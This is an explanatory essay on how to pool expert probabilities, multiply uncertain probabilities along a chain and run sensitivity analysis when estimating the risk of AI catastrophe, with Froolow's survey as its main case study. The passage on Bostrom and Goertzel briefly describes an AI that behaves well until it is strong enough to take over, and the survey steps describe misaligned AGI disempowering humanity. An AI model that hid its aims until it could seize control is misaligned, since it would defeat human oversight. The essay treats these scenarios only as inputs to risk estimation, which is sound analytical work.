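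The linear pool's failure is less serious than it looks, because the warning sign is also evidence about the experts. Suppose the sign appears before 90 per cent of catastrophes and in 10 per cent of other cases. The more worried expert then gave it a 50 per cent chance of appearing, and the other gave it 18 per cent. If the modeller reweights the experts 50 to 18 once the sign appears, the linear pool of their updated opinions is 79 per cent, the same as if the modeller had averaged first and then updated. The problem arises only if the modeller keeps equal weights after seeing which expert predicted better.

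Averaging assumes that the experts have the same evidence. If their evidence differs, the right probability may lie outside the range of their estimates, where no average can fall. Alex Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, gives the example of two experts who start at 50 per cent and, on independent evidence, both move to 25 per cent. Each has found evidence of three to one against the event, so their combined probability should be 10 per cent. If they had both started at 10 per cent and risen to 25 per cent, it should be 50 per cent. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them in such cases, but the modeller then has to know what the experts believed beforehand and how much of their evidence overlaps.

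The choice of rule also matters when experts give whole distributions. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The linear pool of their distributions has two peaks, near 70 and 30 per cent, even though their combined evidence is 100 heads in 200 tosses. Geometric pooling correctly gives one peak at 50 per cent, but the distribution is too wide, as if they had seen only 100 tosses in total.

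### Splitting an event into parts

The linear pool has an advantage over the geometric mean of odds when a question has more than two possible answers. Mennen imagines three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts. Each expert gives 50 per cent to a different outcome and 25 per cent to each of the others. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third, as it does under the linear pool. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5 per cent, so the probabilities add up to less than 100 per cent.

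Rescaling fixes the total, but then the pooled probability of an outcome is 32.5 per cent if the modeller asks about it alone and 33.3 per cent if they ask about all three. A panel's pooled probability of AI catastrophe could similarly change because a questionnaire listed misuse and loss of control separately. Dietrich and List explain that, with more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that avoids this dependence on how the outcomes are listed and also preserves unanimous opinions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can both avoid this dependence and satisfy external Bayesianity unless it follows one expert.

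### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, argued in 2021 that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default. His reasons include that it is externally Bayesian and that the linear pool discards information from extreme opinions. If an insider with privileged information says 0.01 per cent and an outsider says 10 per cent, Sevilla thinks the pooled probability should differ noticeably from what it would be if the insider had said 0.1 per cent.

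He also relies on forecasting records. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared averaging rules using forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median. It did better still after "extremising", which raises the pooled odds to a power above one to push the probability towards 0 or 100 per cent.

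A later test scored each rule on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (the Brier score, for which lower is better). The geometric mean of probabilities did best of the unweighted rules at 0.128, compared with 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the linear pool. Sevilla attributed this to Metaculus users overestimating how often things happen, since the geometric mean of probabilities lowers every answer, but its lead disappeared when he reran the test later. Weighting mattered more than the formula, as giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool's score to 0.122.

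These records are evidence for Sevilla's default, but they aren't conclusive for AI risk. Forecasters in both datasets were underconfident at least some of the time, which favoured any rule that gave more extreme answers. When Sevilla extremised both rules by the best amount for each, their Brier scores were the same, and the geometric mean of odds did better only on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The Metaculus test also covered only forecasts between 1 and 99 per cent. The rules differ most outside that range, where many opinions about AI catastrophe lie.

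The best rule also depends on how one penalises errors. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each scoring rule that rewards honesty with the averaging rule that has the largest guaranteed gain over trusting an expert picked at random. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds for the logarithmic score. If two experts give 10 and 50 per cent, the linear pool gives 30 per cent, which cuts the expected Brier penalty by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of odds gives 25 per cent, which cuts the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.11 either way.

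Sevilla makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, one model might assume that transformative AI will come from systems like today's, and another that it will come from emulated brains. At most one of them is right, so the modeller should use

P(event) = Σ P(model i is right) × P(event given model i),

which is a linear pool weighted by the probability of each model. The two-coin case has this form. He also suggests leaving out badly calibrated outliers, or using the median if that isn't possible.

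### Ord's objections

The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, objected that the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. With the linear pool, the gamble has an expected value of about 25 and is the better choice. The geometric mean of odds reduces that value to about 5, which makes the certain option better. Ord thinks the linear pool is right here.

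He then lowers the second expert's figure to 0.0000001 per cent. The linear pool stays at about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001 per cent, which makes the gamble look bad even with a prize of 500,000. If one expert said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever everyone else thought.

Sevilla replied that these examples are persuasive because they suggest that one expert is right and the other wrong, a case he treats as an exception. If both have taken everything into account, including each other's arguments, he still favours the geometric mean of odds. Another reply was that well-calibrated experts would hardly ever disagree so much unless one of them knew something decisive. Ord answered that scientists do report such numbers, because they don't allow for their model being wrong. That seems true of much risk analysis, and it is a good reason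 not to let one very low estimate of AI risk determine the combined estimate.

Ord also gave an example that goes the other way. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10 and 0.1 per cent, which implies expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years if the chance stays constant. The average of these lifespans is 505 years, but the linear pool of the probabilities implies 20 years and the geometric mean of odds about 96. In this case it is better to calculate the expected lifespan from each expert's probability and then average the results.

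In his last example, no average of the players' estimates gives the right probability. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50 per cent chance of winning. Either of them would have given the third player no chance if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win.

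Ord concluded that no formula can be right in general if its only input is a list of probabilities, and Sevilla accepted that his default needed more conditions. For a decision about AI risk that depends on expected losses, the linear pool is the better choice if the experts' disagreement comes from rival world views, one of which is roughly right. The geometric mean of odds is more attractive if they share a broad picture and differ in how they read the same evidence. Neither description fits a real panel perfectly, so it is sensible to calculate both. (They differ widely for a 42-person survey of AI risk, covered in the next section.)

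### What a single number hides

Even a correct average leaves out information. In the two-coin case, the probability of heads on one toss is 50 per cent, as it is for a fair coin, but the probability of two heads in a row is 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a fair coin. It would also be useful to find out which coin had been selected, whereas with a fair coin there is nothing to find out. Learning why experts disagree is useful in the same way, and the Forecasting Research Institute has brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk to look for the causes of their disagreement.

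*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) is an early attempt to model such a disagreement, between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects a weak AI with bad values to give itself away first. Bostrom also thinks safe goals are harder to instil, and that an AI would tend to keep whatever goals it has. The model multiplies six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set three of them to 1 for convenience and chose the other three themselves after reading both men's arguments.

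| Probability that | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 0.1 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 0.3 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Product: catastrophe | 51% | 10% | |

Baum and colleagues chose their own weights, took a linear pool (a weighted average) of the two experts' probabilities at each step, and got 25 per cent. Equal weights gave 26 per cent. The two sets of weights are very different, so the results agree largely by luck. Averaging the experts' final answers instead gives 31 per cent. That method treats either Bostrom or Goertzel as right about everything, whereas averaging at each step allows Bostrom to be right about containment and Goertzel about goals.

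The pooled figure also hides a disagreement about what to do. Bostrom favours isolating a powerful AI, and Goertzel favours an open project. Isolation makes containment easier, but an AI with less human contact may find it harder to learn human values. Suppose isolation cuts the probability of failed containment by 15 per cent (from 60 to 51 on Bostrom's numbers) and adds 10 percentage points to the probability of unsafe goals. The risk then falls from 51 to 48 per cent on Bostrom's numbers but rises from 10 to 10.6 per cent on Goertzel's. With equal weights at each step, it falls from 26 to 25 per cent. A modeller who saw only that result would recommend isolation without knowing that it makes things worse if Goertzel is right. (Methods that keep the whole set of opinions, covered later, avoid this.)

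Baum and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrative and could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They note that even the lower answer, 10 per cent, would justify serious precautions, but that conclusion depends on the three probabilities they set to 1, including the chance that anyone builds a self-improving AI. If that chance were 10 per cent, Goertzel's figure would fall to 1 per cent and Bostrom's to about 5 per cent.

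## Multiplying uncertain probabilities along a chain of steps

Even after pooling, a modeller who multiplies one number per step treats each number as known. The modeller can instead enter several possible values for each step and calculate the distribution of results. Different types of average of that distribution can vary severalfold. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates (online name Froolow), relies on such a gap to argue that people who worry about AI catastrophe overestimate its probability almost tenfold.

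### Why the mean stays put while the typical result falls

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the uncertain probabilities of n steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The chain's result is P = X₁ × … × Xₙ. If learning the true probability of one step would tell the modeller nothing about the others, then

E[P] = E[X₁] × … × E[Xₙ],

where E stands for the mean. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore has no effect on the mean of the result. For example, suppose there are six steps and each is equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 per cent. The mean for each step is 50 per cent, so the mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.56 per cent, exactly as if every step were known to be 50 per cent.

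The typical value of P is lower than its mean. The geometric mean of P is the product of the steps' geometric means, and a geometric mean is always below the ordinary mean if the values vary. Here each step's geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 40 per cent, so the geometric mean of P is 0.4⁶, or 0.41 per cent. The median is also 0.41 per cent, which is the result when three steps are low and three are high. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, 42 give a result below the mean. The seven combinations with at most one low step contribute about two-thirds of the mean.

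The results are lopsided because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. In a chain whose steps are usually about 60 per cent, raising one step to 100 per cent multiplies the result by 1.67, but lowering it to 10 per cent divides the result by six. Longer chains are more lopsided. If c is the standard deviation of each step's probability divided by its mean, the same ratio for the product is √((1 + c²)ⁿ − 1), where n is the number of steps. In the example, c is 0.6 and the ratio for all six steps is 2.3.

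### Steps that are high or low together

The rule for the mean fails if the uncertainties are related. For two steps,

E[X₁X₂] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] + Cov(X₁, X₂),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. With two steps at 20 or 80 per cent, the mean of the product is 25 per cent if they are independent. If they always match, the product is 64 per cent half the time and 4 per cent the other half, which gives a mean of 34 per cent. If they are always opposite, the product is always 16 per cent.

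The effect builds up along a longer chain:

| Six steps | Mean of product | Geometric mean of product |
|---|---|---|
| Each known to be 50% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| Each 20% or 80%, independently | 1.56% | 0.41% |
| All 20% or all 80% | 13.1% | 0.41% |

Correlation raises the mean more than eightfold here but leaves the geometric mean unchanged, because the geometric mean depends only on the distribution of values at each step, not on how values are paired across steps.

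Carlsmith's conditional probabilities account for dependence between the events, but not for errors that several estimates share. For instance, someone who underestimates how capable AI will become may also underestimate the incentive to deploy it, the damage it would do and the difficulty of stopping it.

Nuclear engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi explains in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* that failure data for similar components may come from a common source, so errors in those data affect the estimates for all of them. Suppose two identical pumps share an unknown failure probability, equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent. The probability that both fail is the mean of the squared probability, about 1.8 in 10,000. Squaring the mean probability of 1 per cent gives only 1 in 10,000, because it ignores the fact that the pumps share the same unknown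 value. Risk-calculation guidance from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, covers this correlation.

A similar issue arises when catastrophe requires several layers of protection to fail. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should give a higher probability of catastrophe than first seems right, because of how the layers relate to one another. A simple calculation shows how large such an effect can be. If each of four layers has its own failure probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the mean probability that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If all four share one such probability, the mean is 20 per cent.

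### The method's origin in the Fermi paradox

Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that it should seemingly contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. The usual argument uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life arises. Most people who use it enter a single number for each factor.

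Sandberg and colleagues use nine made-up factors to illustrate the danger of multiplying point estimates. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to 0.1, the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the draws. The expected number of civilisations, averaged over all draws, is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The median is only about 9, and in many draws the expected number is far below one.

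Published figures for the number of civilisations span 11 powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues then picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times to get what they call synthetic point estimates. These had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, with a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one. When they used their own assessment of the scientific uncertainty instead, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of fewer than one was 52 per cent.

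This procedure combines one author's view of planets with another's view of life, so it assumes that optimism about one factor doesn't make an author more likely to be optimistic about the next. That may not be true, since Sandberg and colleagues note that results from the Drake equation seem to depend heavily on the author's general optimism or pessimism. They did test two physical reasons why the factors might be correlated, gamma-ray bursts and the spread of life between planets, and found modest effects.

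### Froolow's survey

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had put the risk of AI catastrophe at 15 per cent and said that an estimate of 3 per cent would greatly change its priorities. The essay later won one of the third prizes in a similar contest that Open Philanthropy held in 2023. Schukraft (2023) cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

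Froolow searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for each step to catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it that gave different probabilities. The contest question differed slightly from Carlsmith's. It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally as capable as people, would be invented, and it covered only catastrophes in which AI is out of control. Froolow therefore dropped Carlsmith's first premise and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Froolow then recruited 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

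| Step, if AGI is invented and the steps above have happened | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
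| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts gave higher overall estimates mainly because they were more pessimistic about stopping an AI that tries to take over. Froolow suggests a selection effect, in which people who find AI worrying are more likely to become experts on it.

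To account for the uncertainty, Froolow built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each was the product of six probabilities, one per step, with the respondent for each step chosen at random. About half of the forecasts gave a risk below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty gave a risk of 50 per cent or more. Their mean was about 9.6 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds gave 1.6 per cent, the essay's headline estimate.

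Froolow attributes the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent to the fact that one low probability makes the whole product low, however high the others are. If four steps come out at 60 per cent and the fifth at 10, the product is already down to about 1 per cent, and even 100 per cent at the last step can't raise it. To check the method, Froolow reran it on Carlsmith's own numbers, varying each by no more than 1 per cent, and got almost exactly Carlsmith's original answer. So the low results come from the spread in people's answers, but the check doesn't show whether 1.6 per cent is a good summary of those results.

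### Where the tenfold drop comes from

A commenter on the essay predicted that the mean of the 5,000 chains would match the product of the six steps' arithmetic means, because the simulation draws each step independently. Froolow checked and got 9.74 per cent for the product, compared with 9.65 per cent from the simulation, so the simulation isn't needed to find the mean alone.

This also means that uncertainty along the chain explains none of the fall from 18.7 to 9.7 per cent, which comes from how Froolow averaged people's answers at each step. The averages in the table above are geometric means of odds, which give a lot of weight to answers very close to 100 per cent. For answers of 50, 99 and 99.99 per cent, the geometric mean of odds is 99.0 per cent and the ordinary mean is 83.0. Over six steps with many high answers, using geometric means of odds instead of ordinary means nearly doubles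 the product.

The rest of the fall, from 9.6 to 1.6 per cent, comes from summarising the finished chains with the geometric mean of odds instead of the ordinary mean. So this rule raises Froolow's estimate when applied at each step and lowers it when applied at the end. The difference between 18.7 and 1.6 per cent mostly reflects this change in where the rule is applied.

Another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. If people's answers to different steps were unrelated, the two methods should give about the same distribution.

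| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 mixed chains | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own chain | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some of the difference arises because the two calculations handle missing answers differently. But the pattern is what positive correlation would produce. The mean rises by four-fifths because the same people tend to give high answers at several steps. A geometric mean of probabilities wouldn't change. The geometric mean of odds rises somewhat, because odds grow faster than probabilities as the risk gets high, and chains that keep each person's answers together reach high values more often.

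Froolow regards the respondents as fairly consistent because the product of their average answers, 18.7 per cent, is close to the 23.2 per cent they gave when asked directly. But the direct figure is a geometric mean of odds across people, so it should be compared with the 2.3 per cent obtained by multiplying out each person's own chain, which is about a tenth as large. Respondents may not have fully assumed at each step that the earlier steps had happened, or they may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. Either would make the chain's result understate what they believe. They may also never have worked out what their own answers implied, in which case the direct figure is the unreliable one.

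### Mixing an optimist with a pessimist

One commenter gave an extreme example. An optimist puts every step at 10 per cent, which makes the overall risk one in a million. A pessimist puts every step at 99 per cent, which makes it 94 per cent. With equal weight on each person:

- The mean of their overall answers is 47 per cent.
- The mean over mixed chains is ((0.10 + 0.99)/2)⁶, or 2.6 per cent.
- The geometric mean of their overall odds gives 0.4 per cent.

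As with Bostrom and Goertzel, averaging the totals assumes that one person is right about every step, while mixing chooses between them independently and with equal odds at each step. In 62 of the 64 possible mixtures, the optimist is right about at least one step and the pessimist about at least one other. That could make sense if the two people knew about different things, say economics and computer security, but it makes little sense if they differ because only one of them thinks advanced AI will be hard to control.

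Another reason to doubt the mixing here is that a question about the sixth step assumes the first five have happened, and the pessimist expected them far more than the optimist did. Mixed chains still give the optimist half the weight at that step. If the modeller instead starts from equal weights and updates them after each step, the pessimist's weight should rise to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.10), or 91 per cent, after the first step and to 99 per cent after the second. The pooled probabilities of the six steps are then about 55, 91, 98, 99, 99 and 99 per cent, and their product is 47 per cent.

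Real disagreements are less extreme, and the right treatment probably lies between assuming that one person is right throughout and assuming that each step is a separate toss-up. If a modeller considers these two assumptions equally likely, the mean is about 25 per cent. That is still almost ten times the figure for fully mixed chains, because most of the risk comes from the modest chance that the pessimist is right about every step.

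Froolow called correlation the biggest limitation of the essay but defended the result on three grounds. First, the correlations between respondents' answers to different steps were modest, though there were more than chance would produce and more were positive than negative. Most involved the step about how hard alignment is. Second, reducing the chain from six steps to four by merging steps that might be near-duplicates barely changed the geometric average. Third, comparing mixed with unmixed chains suggested that correlation lowered the result by about half, which Froolow considered tolerable when people are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

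The first and third points have some merit, although halving a mean risk of 17 per cent is a large error for anyone deciding how much to spend on safety. The second doesn't help much. A geometric mean of probabilities is the same however the steps are correlated, and the geometric mean of odds behaves almost identically when most results are small. The geometric mean of odds was therefore bound to stay about the same when Froolow merged the steps, whether or not correlation mattered, and only the ordinary mean would have revealed the problem.

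Froolow thought 0.4 per cent summarised the optimist's and pessimist's estimates better than 47 per cent because, as Sevilla argued, the linear pool discards information from very low answers. Froolow added that either number alone would mislead and that it is better to look at the whole distribution.

### Low-risk worlds and the probability to bet on

Froolow's essay claims that most sampled worlds are low-risk, meaning that the risk in them is below 3 per cent, and that the best estimate of the risk is 1.6 per cent. The second claim wouldn't follow from the first, even if the first were true.

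Suppose a machine tosses a coin for each of the six steps to set its probability at 20 or 80 per cent, then runs the chain, with new tosses for every run. Most runs have a risk below 1 per cent. But the mean risk is 1.56 per cent, so about 156 of 10,000 runs end in disaster, whereas the geometric mean would give only 41. As in the two-coin case, the probability to bet on is the mean of P over the possible worlds.

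A commenter showed that the essay's distribution rules out 1.6 per cent as the overall probability. About 7.6 per cent of the mixed chains had a risk above 35 per cent. If those chains describe possible worlds, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, to the overall probability.

The argument about the Fermi paradox doesn't have this flaw, because it answers a different kind of question. If the expected number of civilisations is N, the probability of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ. This is almost zero at N = 100 and close to one at N = 0.01, so averaging N before calculating the probability gives the wrong answer. Sandberg and colleagues instead average the probability of an empty galaxy over all the values of N. Similarly, averaging the probability of AI catastrophe over all the chains gives 9.6 per cent if the steps are independent and more if they are positively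 correlated.

If the chains are treated as forecasts to pool rather than as possible worlds, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable rule, but it should be applied to the forecasts of the 42 actual respondents. That gives 2.3 per cent from their chains or 23.2 per cent from their direct answers. The 1.6 per cent comes instead from pooling 5,000 imaginary forecasters, each assembled from several real people. Froolow reports that almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6 per cent, but answers that nearly everyone who used the Drake equation had been wrong too, for the same statistical reason.

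When commenters challenged the choice of average, Froolow expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and accepted that the ordinary mean could be defended. Froolow mainly argued that no single average is enough, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. In an example from the discussion, a house has a 10 per cent chance of catching fire each year, and its owner then learns that a careless electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50 per cent chance of fire and the rest have 1 per cent. The owner's overall risk is still 10 per cent, but paying someone to find out who did the wiring is now well worth it.

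That is a good argument for looking at the distribution, but the survey can't show whether AI risk has this form. As a commenter pointed out, one person might say 50 per cent because they think the outcome really is a coin toss, and another because they think control is either very easy or very hard. Froolow's method treats the two answers as identical. The spread in its results measures how much respondents disagree with one another, which may be quite different from how much the risk varies between the worlds each of them considers possible.

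The claim that most sampled worlds are low-risk isn't robust. In Froolow's main analysis, about half of the chains gave a risk below 3 per cent, but that share fell to 35 to 40 per cent with only the experts' answers and was similarly low with an adjusted version of the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The 1.6 per cent figure isn't robust either, because a few very low answers appeared in a large share of the mixed chains. It rose to about 7 per cent when Froolow, at a commenter's suggestion, removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step.

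The mean and the geometric average therefore lead to opposite answers to the contest's question. A mean of 9.6 or 17.3 per cent would not have moved the Future Fund far from its own 15 per cent, whereas 1.6 or 2.3 per cent would have been below its threshold of 3. All four figures use the same 42 people's answers and the same six steps. (Froolow's second essay changes the steps themselves.)

A better survey could remove some of this ambiguity. Froolow asked for one number per step, and some respondents said this was not enough because they thought a step was either very likely or very unlikely. A modeller could ask each person for a range at each step, which would separate that person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. The modeller could also ask how each person's later answers would change if an earlier step turned out to be at the top of its range. This would measure the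 correlation directly, so the modeller wouldn't have to assume it is zero or guess it from 42 sets of answers.

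## Measuring which inputs drive the result

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a result is, but not which inputs make it uncertain. Modellers use sensitivity analysis to identify those inputs, which can help them decide which ones deserve more research and which can safely stay at a single value. They can measure an input's importance in several ways, which sometimes rank the same inputs differently.

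To compare them, suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards fail. The first fails with probability p₁, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the first fails, the second fails with probability p₂, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, whatever p₁ is. The probability of catastrophe is Y = p₁ × p₂, so it is 0.04, 0.06, 0.36 or 0.54, with a mean of 0.25.

### Changing one input at a time

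The simplest method is to change one input and hold the others fixed. With p₂ at its mean of 0.5, moving p₁ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises Y from 0.05 to 0.45. With p₁ at 0.5, moving p₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 raises Y from 0.20 to 0.30. By this measure, p₁ matters four times as much as p₂.

Varying one input at a time takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it can't detect interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Raising p₂ from the bottom to the top of its range adds 0.02 to Y if p₁ is 0.1, but 0.18 if p₁ is 0.9. The method also never produces a probability above 0.45, although Y can reach 0.54 when both inputs are high.

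Changing one input at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains this with geometry. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, and those tested by changing one input at a time from the centre all lie within the largest ball that fits inside it. The ball takes up about half of the cube with three inputs, 8 per cent with six (the number in Carlsmith's chain), and less than 0.25 per cent with ten. According to the paper, the method is adequate only if the model is known to be linear, which a product of probabilities isn't.

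The ranking can also depend on whether each input is changed by the same proportion or by the same number of percentage points. Raising the probability of any one of Carlsmith's six premises by a tenth of its value raises the product by a tenth, so all six look equally important. Raising each in turn by ten percentage points makes the two 40 per cent premises look most important, since each takes the product from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. Neither calculation accounts for how uncertain Carlsmith is about each premise.

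### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from varying all the inputs together and dividing up the variance of the result. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, describe two of them. For an input X, they are

first-order index = Var(E[Y given X]) / Var(Y),

total-order index = E[Var(Y given every input except X)] / Var(Y).

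To get the first-order index of p₁, the modeller calculates the mean of Y for each value of p₁. These means are 0.05 and 0.45, and their variance is 0.04. The variance of Y is 0.0441, so the index is 0.04/0.0441, or 91 per cent. For p₂, the means are 0.20 and 0.30, their variance is 0.0025, and the index is 6 per cent. The remaining variance of 0.0016, or 4 per cent, comes from the interaction between the two inputs. (The three shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) The total-order index adds an input's interactions to its own share, so it is 94 per cent for p₁ and 9 per cent for p₂.

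The first-order index is the share of the variance that would vanish, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. The variance would fall from 0.0441 to 0.0001 if p₁ turned out to be 0.1, and to 0.0081 if it turned out to be 0.9. The average of these is 0.0041, a reduction of 91 per cent. Learning a particular value can also raise the variance. If p₂ turned out to be 0.6, the variance would rise to 0.0576, because uncertainty about the first safeguard matters more when the second is less reliable.

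A modeller choosing what to research would look at first-order indices, such as the 45 per cent for efficiency progress in Tadepalli's takeoff model. For simplifying a model, the modeller would use total-order indices, because an input can safely be fixed only if both its own effect and its interactions with other inputs are negligible.

In a larger model, the modeller estimates the indices by simulation. Across many pairs of runs that share the value of one input but have independent draws of all the others, the correlation between paired results estimates that input's first-order index. Across pairs that share every input except that one, half the average squared difference between paired results, divided by the variance of the results, estimates its total-order index. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a common design needs N(p + 2) runs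 for p inputs, where N is the size of the basic sample. A six-input model with N = 10,000 takes 80,000 runs. That is quick for a chain of probabilities but can be impractical for a model that takes an hour to run.

Inputs with low first-order indices can still matter through their interactions. In the last section's chain of six steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 per cent, the first-order index of each step is only 6.8 per cent. The six add up to 41 per cent, and interactions account for the other 59. Counting interactions, each step has a total-order index of 31 per cent. The six inputs together account for all the uncertainty, but learning any one of them would barely reduce it on average. This is typical of long chains, because a high value at one step has little effect unless the other steps are high too.

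An input can matter a lot even if its first-order index is zero. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the result is their product. Someone who learns only X₁ still has to treat −1 and 1 as equally likely results, and the same is true of X₂. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, but both total-order indices are 100 per cent because the two inputs together determine the result. A gap between an input's two indices shows that it interacts with other inputs, but not which ones. To find out, the modeller has to examine pairs or larger groups of inputs, and *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs.

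The indices divide up the variance properly only if the inputs are independent, which is a more serious problem for AI risk models. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are always high together or low together, perhaps because both depend on how capable AI becomes. Then Y is either 0.04 or 0.54, and learning either input reveals which. Both first-order indices are 100 per cent, so they add up to 200 per cent. They still show that learning either input would remove all the uncertainty, but they are not shares of that uncertainty.

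### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is only one way to describe uncertainty, and two quite different distributions can have the same mean and variance. Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead. The definition in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures* (2019) amounts to

δ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y given X)| dy ],

where f(y) is the probability density of the result and f(y given X) is its density once X is known. Delta is zero if learning X would never change the distribution, and it approaches one if learning X would change it almost completely. For results that can take only a few separate values, the modeller adds up the differences in probability instead of integrating.

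Delta can pick up an effect that the first-order Sobol index misses. For example, attackers might be equally likely to work alone or to coordinate. If they work alone, they do $10 billion of damage for certain. If they coordinate, they do either nothing or $20 billion, with equal odds. The mean is $10 billion in both cases, so the first-order index for coordination is zero. But delta for coordination is 0.5, and someone who learns that attackers coordinate has to plan for a 50 per cent chance of a $20 billion loss, up from 25 per cent.

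In the two-safeguard example, however, delta is 0.5 for both inputs. Learning either one rules out two of the four possible values of Y, and delta does not reflect how far apart those values are, even though p₁ separates about 5 per cent from about 45 per cent, while p₂ might only separate 4 per cent from 6. If the modeller smoothed the four values into a continuous curve, p₂ would get a lower delta, but how much lower would depend on the amount of smoothing. This dependence is a practical weakness because modellers usually have to estimate the densities from a limited number of simulated results.

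Delta has the advantage of staying the same whether the modeller measures risk as a probability or as its logarithm, while Sobol indices change. If the output is the logarithm of Y, the inputs' contributions add instead of multiplying, so the interaction disappears, and p₁ accounts for 97 per cent of the variance.

### Shapley attribution

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to variance, the modeller imagines learning the inputs one at a time, notes how much variance each removes on average, and averages the results over every possible order. Learning p₁ removes 0.04 of the total variance of 0.0441 if it comes first and 0.0416 if it comes after p₂. The average is 0.0408, which gives p₁ a "Shapley effect" of 93 per cent and leaves 7 per cent for p₂. When the inputs are independent, this method splits each interaction equally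 among the inputs involved.

| Measure | First safeguard (p₁) | Second safeguard (p₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Y, one input at a time | 0.40 | 0.10 |
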